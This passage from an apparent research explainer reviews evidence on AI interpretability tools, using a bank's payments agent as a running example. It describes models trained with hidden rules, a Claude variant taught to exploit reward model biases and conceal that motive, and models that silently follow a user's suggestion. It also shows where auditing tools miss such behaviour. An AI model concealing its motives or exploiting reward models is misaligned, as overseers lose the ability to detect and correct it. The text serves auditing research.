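The two LLaMA results come from very few runs. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise in attention at only one distance, 5 tokens, so the intervention may not have changed attention at all at 40 to 90 tokens, where a relay should matter most.

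When the researchers inserted commas at likely clause boundaries, GPT-2's probability for a target word 80 tokens later fell by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random content words. They infer that function tokens matter because of the information in their activations, not the attention they receive. That is plausible, but they inserted the content words at random positions, which may account for some of the difference.

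Dangal and Shakya also gave models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the models ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84 percent of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5 percent. Attention fell less with distance in OPT-1.3B, the model that scored higher, so Dangal and Shakya seem to be wrong that this result is the opposite of what the attention measurements would predict. Their stronger evidence is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention had fallen. Even this is uncertain, because the facts were also further apart from each other in the longer texts.

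The experiment tests a general theory about function words, and its result does not show that any particular attention map is wrong. To check a map of the payments agent, the bank would have to lower the weight on the email's account number and see whether the transfer changes. As a control, it could do the same to a random token with a similar weight.

### Deleting words to test a heatmap

Researchers usually test token attribution by deleting words according to their scores. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed. Sufficiency measures how well the model reproduces the original output from those words alone. A deletion curve tracks the probability of the original output as words are removed in steps, from the highest score to the lowest, and a faster fall indicates a better heatmap.

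The two measures can disagree. Suppose the account number appears twice, the agent needs only one copy, and a heatmap highlights only the copy in the email. Deleting that copy changes nothing, because the agent can use the other one, so the heatmap fails on comprehensiveness. But if the highlighted copy is kept and the other is deleted, the agent can still write the transfer, so the heatmap does perfectly on sufficiency. A heatmap that highlights both copies does well on both measures.

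A more basic problem is that deleting words produces unnatural text. Training data rarely includes invoices with a third of their words missing, so a model's output may change simply because the text is unfamiliar. For most models, deletion tests therefore fail Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

Soft-NC and Soft-NS are gentler versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the numbers that represent the other tokens to zero. Soft-NC instead removes each token with that probability. Both then measure how far the next-token probabilities move.

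Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these measures. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the output changes less even if the scores are meaningless. On movie reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 tokens and got 0.089.

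Huang and Chan address this by making every method keep the same share of the text. They raise all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. For example, the scores 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. To reach a π of 0.6, α must be 0.5, which turns the scores into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The words' ranking by score stays the same. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

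With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than chance only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the tasks or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

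Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients and had the best average comprehensiveness score for both models. But for each dataset and model, they chose the number of layers it uses based on results on the same measures, which probably gave it an advantage. They also acknowledge that inputs with some tokens set to zero may still differ from natural text.

### What CAGE and HETA won

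Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE, which follows influence through the model's earlier sentences, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each of five attribution methods, they compared the usual row attribution with a CAGE version built from the same underlying scores. They then deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in their main results, with average gains of 11 percent on two datasets and 16 percent on math problems.

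This is fairly good evidence that influence through earlier sentences matters. But some of the improvements were tiny, such as from 0.235 to 0.232 on a scale where lower is better. The test also replaced deleted sentences with end-of-text tokens, which four of the five underlying methods use to represent missing text. CAGE also improved the results of the fifth method, ReAGent, which fills gaps with plausible words instead.

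In another test, which didn't depend on deletion, Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of math problems and checked whether the scores favored the original sentences. A sentence counted as covered if it received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. For sentence deletion on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it raised coverage from 26 to 44 percent, so more than half of the relevant sentences were still outside the range. The measure also assumes that every sentence in the original problem matters about equally to the model, which may not be true.

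HETA's lead looks much larger. In one benchmark, a model has to connect related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", across distracting sentences. With GPT-J-6B, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC and the next best method scored 2.05. But Pramanik and colleagues used these measures without controlling how much text each method keeps. Huang and Chan did not test HETA, so nobody knows how much of its lead would remain after their correction.

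Pramanik and colleagues also built a dataset of 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that answers a question. The score is the share of attribution on the science passage minus the share on the story, so it can't exceed 1, yet they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. The scores must be on some other scale, which makes the size of HETA's lead hard to interpret. They describe some of the dataset's labels as human annotations, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking produced them.

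The dataset also tests whether a heatmap highlights the text a model should use, which may differ from the text it does use. For example, one passage explains that photosynthesis mainly takes place in leaves. A language model has probably learned this in training and could answer without the passage. A faithful heatmap would then give the passage little weight and get a low score.

A method that wins a deletion test is better than its rivals at ranking words by the effect of removing them, but its ranking may still be too unreliable to act on. The test also favors methods that resemble it. Huang and Chan note that a method that scores tokens by zeroing them out should in theory be unbeatable on a test that zeroes tokens and measures the change in probability.

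Even a perfect score on comprehensiveness and sufficiency can leave the employee's main question unanswered, because a heatmap that highlights both copies of the account number gets that score whether or not the agent requires the documents to match.

### Disagreement and scrambled models

The choice of test can determine which attribution method looks best. In Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test on Mistral, attention weights had the best average. In their controlled test of comprehensiveness, which covered two more datasets, attention ranked fourth or lower on both models. When they froze the attention weights during the test, several other methods consistently beat raw attention.

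Individual heatmaps can also suggest opposite readings of the same text. One negative movie review contained the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM highlighted all three words, while other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it. A reader who saw only "positive" shaded might think the model had misread the review. Highlighting the full phrase makes more sense to a person, so that heatmap is more plausible, but this doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Methods can also disagree when neither is broken, as deletion and Shapley values did when they gave different correct answers for the duplicated account number. The employee can't determine which heatmap is faithful by counting how many agree.

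Another check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the explanation again. If the heatmap stays the same, it reflects the text or the method instead of the model's training. VISTA would fail this check because its calculation never uses the model. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can change when the model does and still be wrong about both versions.

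The same check matters for sparse autoencoders, because a readable feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different activations. An autoencoder trained on those activations could find a feature that responds to the word "invoice", and a labeling model could name it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about invoices. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the model's features with those from a scrambled copy. A feature that responds to fraud in emails with very different wording would be more convincing than one that responds to a single word.

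### Editing a description to steer the model

Researchers can test a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) description of an activation by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Claude had planned the rhyme before it began the second line.

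To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction. They then added this direction to Claude's activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

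The experiment shows that the line break affects the rhyme, but there are reasons for caution. At a strength of 0.5, the added change is half as long as the activation. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the direction may simply have made that word more likely anywhere, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. When they replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The replacement worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

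A successful edit also supports only the part of the description that changed. The description of the couplet contained the false phrase about a white jacket, which appears in both versions. When the researchers subtract one rebuilt activation from the other, the phrase's effect should largely cancel, so the steering can work even though the phrase is false.

The experiment with "reward" and "penalty" avoids the problem of promoting a word. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one, although it always gave an odd one without the code. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a single token and averaged the resulting directions. Adding this average made Claude choose odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did, and every answer was still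 a number.

The random control makes this stronger evidence than the rhyme, though Šekrst and Geld's objection about the instructions still applies. Small changes to the prompt affected whether Claude chose even numbers, and the effect apparently does not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the reverse, changing the activations and checking whether the descriptions changed too. They computed the difference between Claude's activations for a prompt that said it was being tested and for a similar prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the activations made the descriptions mention testing more often in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made such mentions less frequent. The descriptions therefore depend on what is in the activations, at least for the direction given by this difference.

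### Tracing a suggestion the model doesn't mention

The steering experiments start with a description and test whether it is right. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) start with a change to the prompt and look for the activations that transmit its effect. They gave two models accounts of personal conflicts and asked whether each account's author was in the wrong. In half of the cases, they added the user's opinion, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

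The suggestion lowered agreement with an online community's judgments from 76.2 to 72.6 percent for Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and from 72.3 to 62.5 percent for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. The models often did not mention the suggestion. In samples of 500 responses, a keyword search found explicit acknowledgments in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's, though it may have missed some.

Two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, which makes the effect of a suggestion hard to isolate. Im and colleagues therefore hold the response fixed. They run the same text through the model twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and report how much of it an intervention removes:

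recovery = 1 − (gap after the intervention / original gap)

They first trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer to make the model behave as if the suggestion had been added or removed. For DeepSeek, the edits recovered 47.8 percent of the gap. When they trained the network to reproduce the activations instead, recovery fell to 20.4 percent, and for Gemma it became negative, meaning the edits widened the gap. A rebuilt activation can therefore be closer to the original and still produce less accurate behavior, which matters for NLAs because their training also rewards accurate reconstruction of activations.

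The researchers used integrated gradients to find the most influential edits, then checked the scores by removing selected edits one at a time. The scores matched the effects of removal fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of an edit matched them less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. Many of the influential edits were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, or in the question "Is the author in the wrong?"

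The edits came from the added network, so Im and colleagues also tested the original models. They ran each model with one version of the prompt and replaced the activations at the filler tokens and the question with those from the other version. This recovered 16.2 percent of the gap for Gemma and 19.3 percent for DeepSeek. These targeted replacements recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as replacing the same number of activations at random positions.

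The chosen tokens transmit some of the suggestion's influence, but replacing them left more than four-fifths of the gap. Filler tokens mattered more in Gemma and the question mattered more in DeepSeek. The question comes right after the suggestion, so its activations can contain information about what the user thinks. The influence of the spaces and line breaks is more surprising, and a viewer that hides them to make a map more readable would also hide part of that influence.

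The bank could apply the same idea to the line "our bank details have changed" in the supplier's email. It could hold the agent's response fixed, remove the line and see how the probabilities for the account number change. This would show whether the line affects the payment even if the agent never mentions it. But someone has to suspect the line first, because the method only measures the effect of changes that a person chooses.

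## Tests on models with a planted rule or secret

Explanations of an ordinary model are hard to grade because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore train a rule, a goal or a secret word into a model and check whether an auditor with a given tool can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. The bank could train a copy of its payments agent to hold any invoice above €40,000 from a new supplier. It could then test whether an auditor who doesn't know the rule predicts the copy's decisions better with a heatmap than without one.

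Such a result can still mislead, because the auditor might have learned the rule just as easily by asking the copy. A deliberately planted rule may also be easier or harder to find than one a model picked up in ordinary training.

### Hidden decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each copy answers yes or no to a description with ten fields. Some copies decide whether to buy a car based on fields such as its brand, price and color. Others choose films or judge whether a request violates a safety policy. The rules are decision trees that use between one and four of the fields. A simple rule is to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. The researchers kept only copies that followed their rule more than 95 percent of the time.

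They also controlled whether and how the copies explained their answers. A third of the copies learned to add a true reason to each answer, a third to add a false reason based on fields the rule ignores, and a third to give only the answer.

Two language models play the auditor. GPT-5.1 receives ten descriptions with the copy's answers, plus the output of one tool for the same ten descriptions, and writes down a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new descriptions. The table gives the percentage of these decisions that the auditor predicted correctly:

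| Extra information for the auditor | Copies that give no reasons | Copies that give true reasons | Copies that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

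The gradient row measures how sensitive the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores is to each field. RelP is a related method that changes the rules for passing scores backward through the model. When the copy's reasons were absent or false, these two methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

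Even RelP raised prediction accuracy only from 75.0 to 79.7 percent, or about four more correct predictions out of 90. It was much better at showing which fields mattered, raising the F1 score from 61.6 to 78.4 percent. But a rule with four fields can contain 15 separate tests, each with its own threshold, and for those rules accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. Likewise, a good heatmap might show the bank employee that the agent considers the payment amount, but not the threshold above which it would hold a payment.

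### What plain questioning would reveal

A tool can get credit for information that an auditor could have obtained by simply asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. If they had tested only the copies that give true reasons, and had never let the auditor see those reasons, RelP would have appeared to add 6.4 points, from 73.0 to 79.4 percent, but asking for the reason adds 8.8 points.

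They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the conditional mutual information between the tool's output and the model's next decision, given the examples, the model's stated reason and the new description. If I is 0.02, measured with natural logarithms, even a perfect auditor gains at most 10 percentage points from the tool. If the stated reason reveals the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can help.

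The bank should therefore compare any tool with simply asking the agent why it proposed the payment. But the employee doesn't know whether the agent's reasons are true. In the experiment, the auditor did slightly worse with false reasons than with none. Accuracy with RelP hardly changed between the three groups, which is probably the best argument for using it.

### Why gradients did better

Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to five of the fields in 80 of the car-buying copies. With RelP, 56 percent of the variation in scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule, and only 3 percent on which field it was. With the logit lens, the figures were 2 and 47 percent. The lens evidently picked up the subject of the description rather than the factors that determined the decision. For the payments agent, it might list "invoice" and "account" whether or not either affected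 the transfer.

The format of the auditor's information also favored gradients. The auditor got one total per field from the gradient methods, with a note that fields with higher totals were more likely to be in the rule. It got the top 50 tokens for every layer from the logit lens, and the circuit traces were so long that the researchers cut them to about 200,000 tokens. But format can't explain everything, because scores based on SAE features separated the rule's fields from the others no better than chance, and adding the lens's scores for the field names did not help.

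The main comparison did not include attention maps. But Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run 78 experiments over about a day to find a better method. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including some with attention weights and SAE features, and the method it ended up with was 1 to 2 points more accurate than RelP.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, rechecked 80 of the car-buying copies and found that some rules are simpler than they look. Half of the two-field rules they checked depend on only one field, because the researchers had assigned the answers at the ends of each tree at random and different branches sometimes lead to the same answer.

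Results for a single copy can also vary a lot between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP auditor five times on one copy with a three-field rule. It never found the full rule, and its accuracy ranged from 47 to 87 percent. Averaging over 240 copies reduces this variation, so the comparison between tools is fairly reliable. But a bank auditing its one payments agent could get any of those five results.

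### A model with a hidden motive

A model's decision rule does not reveal its aims. To test whether tools can reveal a motive, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The variant first learned from made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the variant to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

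In an auditing game, an auditor has to find the motive behind such odd behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in the original game. It also explains that a model with a planted motive has to withstand direct questions, because a model that readily admits its motive is trivial to catch. Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, offered a way to find the motive without that data.

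Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the task to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different sets of tools. The agent won if its report established that the variant had learned that its odd habits exploited known biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with NLAs won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for those without. All the agents could question the variant, so the elicitation confounder doesn't explain the difference. In a typical win, the agent asked the variant for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and found a mention of known reward model biases in the NLA's description.

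Agents with SAEs were among the others that failed. The SAEs had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting reward models. This may have more to do with the training data than with the technique, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deliberately trained their SAEs on general text without the Oxford documents. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) instead trained SAEs on the part of a model's activations that a set of reference models could not account for. The feature for the planted objective, such as promoting an invented dessert, ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, so someone had to know roughly what to look for.

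The NLA had advantages too. It started as a copy of the variant, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. The researchers also trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old scheme had undervalued it. That change seems reasonable, but it probably helped the NLA agents most.

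When agents could search only the first-stage training data, many found the Oxford documents almost at once, and NLAs didn't help. Agents that also had the later-stage data were less successful because they mostly searched that data instead, but NLAs did help them.

Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment, though it has already used NLAs in pre-release audits. For the bank, the failure rate matters more than the improvement. Even with the best tool, an agent that could spend a whole investigation on one model missed the motive at least 85 percent of the time. An employee with a few minutes per payment is unlikely to do better.

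### How far to trust an oracle's answer

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's activations but does not indicate how reliable its answers are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* tests whether researchers can estimate that reliability. The study uses models that have each learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without ever writing it. An oracle has to name the word from the activations alone. Without them, it could be right at most one time in 20.

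The study compares five ways to attach a confidence level to an answer:

- **Answer probability** is the probability the oracle gives to the word it writes.
- **Agreement** is the share of 20 sampled answers that name the most common word.
- **Written number** is the oracle's reply when someone asks how confident it is from 0 to 100.
- **Scored label** is the probability of the reply "very high" when the oracle must choose one of five confidence labels.
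- **Forced choice** scores all 20 possible words and picks the most likely.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If the answers with 80 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, the gap for those answers is 0.2. AUROC here shows how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 as chance. The table shows the range over four oracles, each with 6,000 trials per method:

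| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Scored label | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking an oracle how sure it is does not help a user tell whether its answer is right. One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time, and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong.

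Forced choice does much better because an oracle that can write anything often answers with a generic word such as "secret" or "password". On those trials, forced choice gave the right word a third to a half of the time. Of the most confident half of its answers, at least nine in ten were right.

This could suit some of the bank's questions. The account numbers in the invoice and the email either match or differ, or one is missing, so the employee could have the oracle score a short list of possibilities. But the bank would first have to test the oracle on payments with known answers, because accuracy on secret words is weak evidence of accuracy on account numbers. Even in the study, accuracy differed about tenfold between words.

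An auditor can't use forced choice to find a motive that isn't on the list, but can still use agreement and answer probability to decide which answers to check first. The auditor also needs to choose the right layer. For one oracle, accuracy was 6 percent with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent with activations from three-quarters of the way through. The researchers chose the better layer for three of the oracles by measuring accuracy on the task itself, which is possible only when someone already knows the secret.

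### The same secret, trained in different ways

These tests would mean little if their results depended on how researchers planted the secret. To measure this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models for *The Model Organism Lottery*, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

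The researchers used seven training methods. For the first six, they trained models on example conversations, documents that describe the quirk, or pairs of answers in which one was preferable, using each kind of material both alone and mixed with unrelated text. For the seventh, they worked the quirk into the preference data from a model's original training, which is closest to how a real flaw might arise. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

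The tools' results still varied widely. The researchers then trained 96 "student" models on the answers of other models, a process called distillation. Students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but an auditor with an activation oracle identified it in 16.3 percent of attempts, compared with 41.1 percent for the models trained directly. The rate was 5.6 percent for students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs.

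Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the special training texts are unnatural in style and leave traces that tools can detect. A student is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it picks up the quirk without the traces. If they are right, many tests with planted secrets overstate how well tools work. Mixing in unrelated text, a common remedy, did not reliably help. The quirk became harder for oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and stayed about the same in four.

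Chance in training probably doesn't explain these differences, since retraining the cake models on the same data in a different order changed the results little. But the ranking of the training methods often changed with the quirk and the base model, so no simple correction would make results from different methods comparable.

The tools also did best when they could compare a model's activations with its activations before it learned the quirk. A bank that buys access to a closed model has neither set. Even with this comparison, SAEs gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

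Planted secrets can also be unnaturally hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that narrow training damages a model's other abilities. The *Pando* copies that give no reasons scored about 14 percent below the original Gemma on a test of general conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on the same rules with preference pairs, which did less damage. Results from the logit lens tended to improve most on the copies that regained the most general ability. In one case, the lens began to rank "BMW" near the top when that brand led to a "no" answer, and the auditor's accuracy rose from 56 to 76 percent.

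This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that tools that fail on short rules with clearly labeled fields are unlikely to succeed on real models, which are more complicated. The argument may hold for SAEs and circuit tracing, but the logit lens may have failed partly because the models were damaged. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and it does not show that the lens would work as well as gradients on undamaged models.

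Wang and colleagues also planted biases in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model that answers medical questions. Some versions chose lower doses for Asian patients, for example, and others chose more aggressive treatment for young patients. Across 163 versions, all three tools that used the model's internals helped an auditor find the racial bias. One of these tools, which steers the model toward honesty, made the auditor's reports on the age bias slightly worse. Questioning alone worked best on versions whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, so the elicitation confounder applies here too.

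The models in the *Lottery* study had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so the differences could be smaller or larger in the systems that companies use. Karvonen and colleagues, who tested tools on ordinary behavior, also consider it unclear whether gains on planted behavior carry over. If the evidence for a tool is that it uncovered one planted secret, a bank considering it should ask for results on several models that learned the secret in different ways, including distilled models, and for the score an auditor gets by questioning the same models without the tool.

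## Tests on ordinary model behaviour

Nobody planted a rule in the bank's payments agent, so the bank also needs evidence from models that researchers have not altered. With no planted rule to look for, researchers compare an explanation with something they can observe. They check whether the model's answer was right, whether the explanation's claims match the text the model read, or what the model does when someone changes the prompt.

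### Sharp attention and correct answers

Suppose the tile supplier's invoice arrives as a scan. The agent reads it with a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, and the employee sees an attention map with one bright spot on the account number. That spot alone doesn't show that the agent read the number correctly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers in three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

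They measured sharpness by entropy, which is low when a few patches of the picture get most of the attention, and by the number of separate regions that the most-attended patches form. Across 3,090 questions, entropy had a correlation of −0.012 with answering correctly, and the number of regions had a correlation of 0.001. The 95 percent confidence intervals stay within 0.05 of zero, so any real relationship is too weak to be useful.

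Accuracy still depended on the patches the models attended to. Masking the 30 percent that received the most attention lowered it by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. The main results don't include a comparison with masking random patches, so some of the drop may come from hiding 30 percent of the picture, regardless of which patches are hidden.

A model may need attention to answer questions correctly even if the sharpness of that attention doesn't indicate which answers are correct. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with sharp attention and 100 with diffuse attention, and get 70 right in each group. Sharpness would then have no correlation with correctness. But if masking the most-attended patches lowered the score to 60 in each group, the model would evidently need those patches. Attention affects which parts of the picture the later layers get information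 from, but those layers can still misinterpret that information, just as a person can look straight at an account number and misread a digit.

In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single concentrated region, and it wrongly answered no. The logit lens, which converts activations from middle layers into token scores, showed the correct answer getting stronger over the first ten layers, then losing to the wrong one at layer 14. The attention map did not show this reversal.

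Mann and colleagues also compared other ways to predict errors on a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. The table gives AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sharpness | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
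| Agreement among ten answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

Attention contains some information about correctness. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of a model scored 0.725, but a person looking at a heatmap could not see the complicated patterns it used. The two measures of sharpness ignore location. A bright spot on the supplier's logo would count as sharp, so the test doesn't show whether attention to the right place predicts a correct answer. Mann and colleagues cite earlier work in which models attended to the right region and still reasoned incorrectly.

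The probe did best for two of the models, but its advantage was less consistent on other benchmarks. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the probability of the model's answer in 7 of 12 comparisons.

To test whether the models use the numbers the probe relies on, the researchers set the ten most important to the probe in one layer to zero. This lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and left Qwen2-VL's unchanged. In LLaVA, removing the top five numbers lowered accuracy by 2 points, or four answers out of 200, while removing five random ones had no effect.

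Asking the same question ten times requires no access to the model's internals. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8 percent of the time. The bank could have the agent read the scan ten times and hold the payment if the account numbers differ. This would catch some misreadings but not a forged invoice, because all ten readings would give the criminal's account number. The three models are small by current standards, and Mann and colleagues acknowledge that attention may be more informative in larger ones.

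### Descriptions that are mostly wrong and still useful

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activations in sentences, so researchers can check the descriptions against the model's input text. Lek and colleagues did this in September 2026 for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into separate claims. A claim failed if the input text contradicted it or did not support it. The judge also answered questions about the text using only the description, such as what the topic was or whether the text named a particular person.

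| Model the NLA describes | Claims that failed | Share of the description they filled | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% |

A description can be mostly false and still help. One source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for Qwen gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader could still infer that the text reveals somebody's real name. Similarly, a description of the payments agent's activations could correctly convey that an email contains a new account number but get every digit wrong.

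The descriptions convey more than the topic. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, like "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Without a description, the judge could only guess who lent the book. At the start of NLA training, descriptions typically raised the probability the judge assigned to the right answer from 50 percent to between 60 and 67 percent. After training, they raised it to between 68 and 82 percent.

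However, training did not make the claims more accurate. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that NLAs for Claude models made many false claims, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe, the share of failed claims rose as reconstruction improved. They cite a July 2026 report by Zhang and Turner in which claims also became less plausible during training. Fraser-Taliente's and Lek's teams may have reached different results because they used different models, texts and AI judges, or because different models wrote the summaries from which their NLAs first learned. Even with Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA, between 61 and 73 percent of claims failed.

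Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes. In their tests, claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

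This advice is reasonable, but it helps a payments employee less than it helps an auditor. The employee already knows that the agent is processing an invoice, and the account number is the kind of detail that NLAs get wrong. Recurrence is not independent confirmation either, because the same NLA describes neighboring tokens with similar activations and can repeat its mistake.

A claim that the text doesn't support can also be right about the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt suggested it, so a judge who compared them with the prompt would probably have marked those claims unsupported. But the claims led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

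The opposite error is also possible. A description may correctly mention the invoice's Friday due date even if the date has no influence on the payment. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation from their count, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say their results cover only claims about the input text. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often NLAs are wrong about why a model acted.

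### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

The bank can test whether the due date matters by changing it and running the agent again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test in August 2026 with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), then used the results to grade tools that read activations.

CHIVE starts with thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behavior and writes a yes-or-no question to test whether a single response shows it. It then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A thorough investigation takes 10 to 15 edits. In one case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. With "I love being accepted"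 instead, the story remained a comedy.

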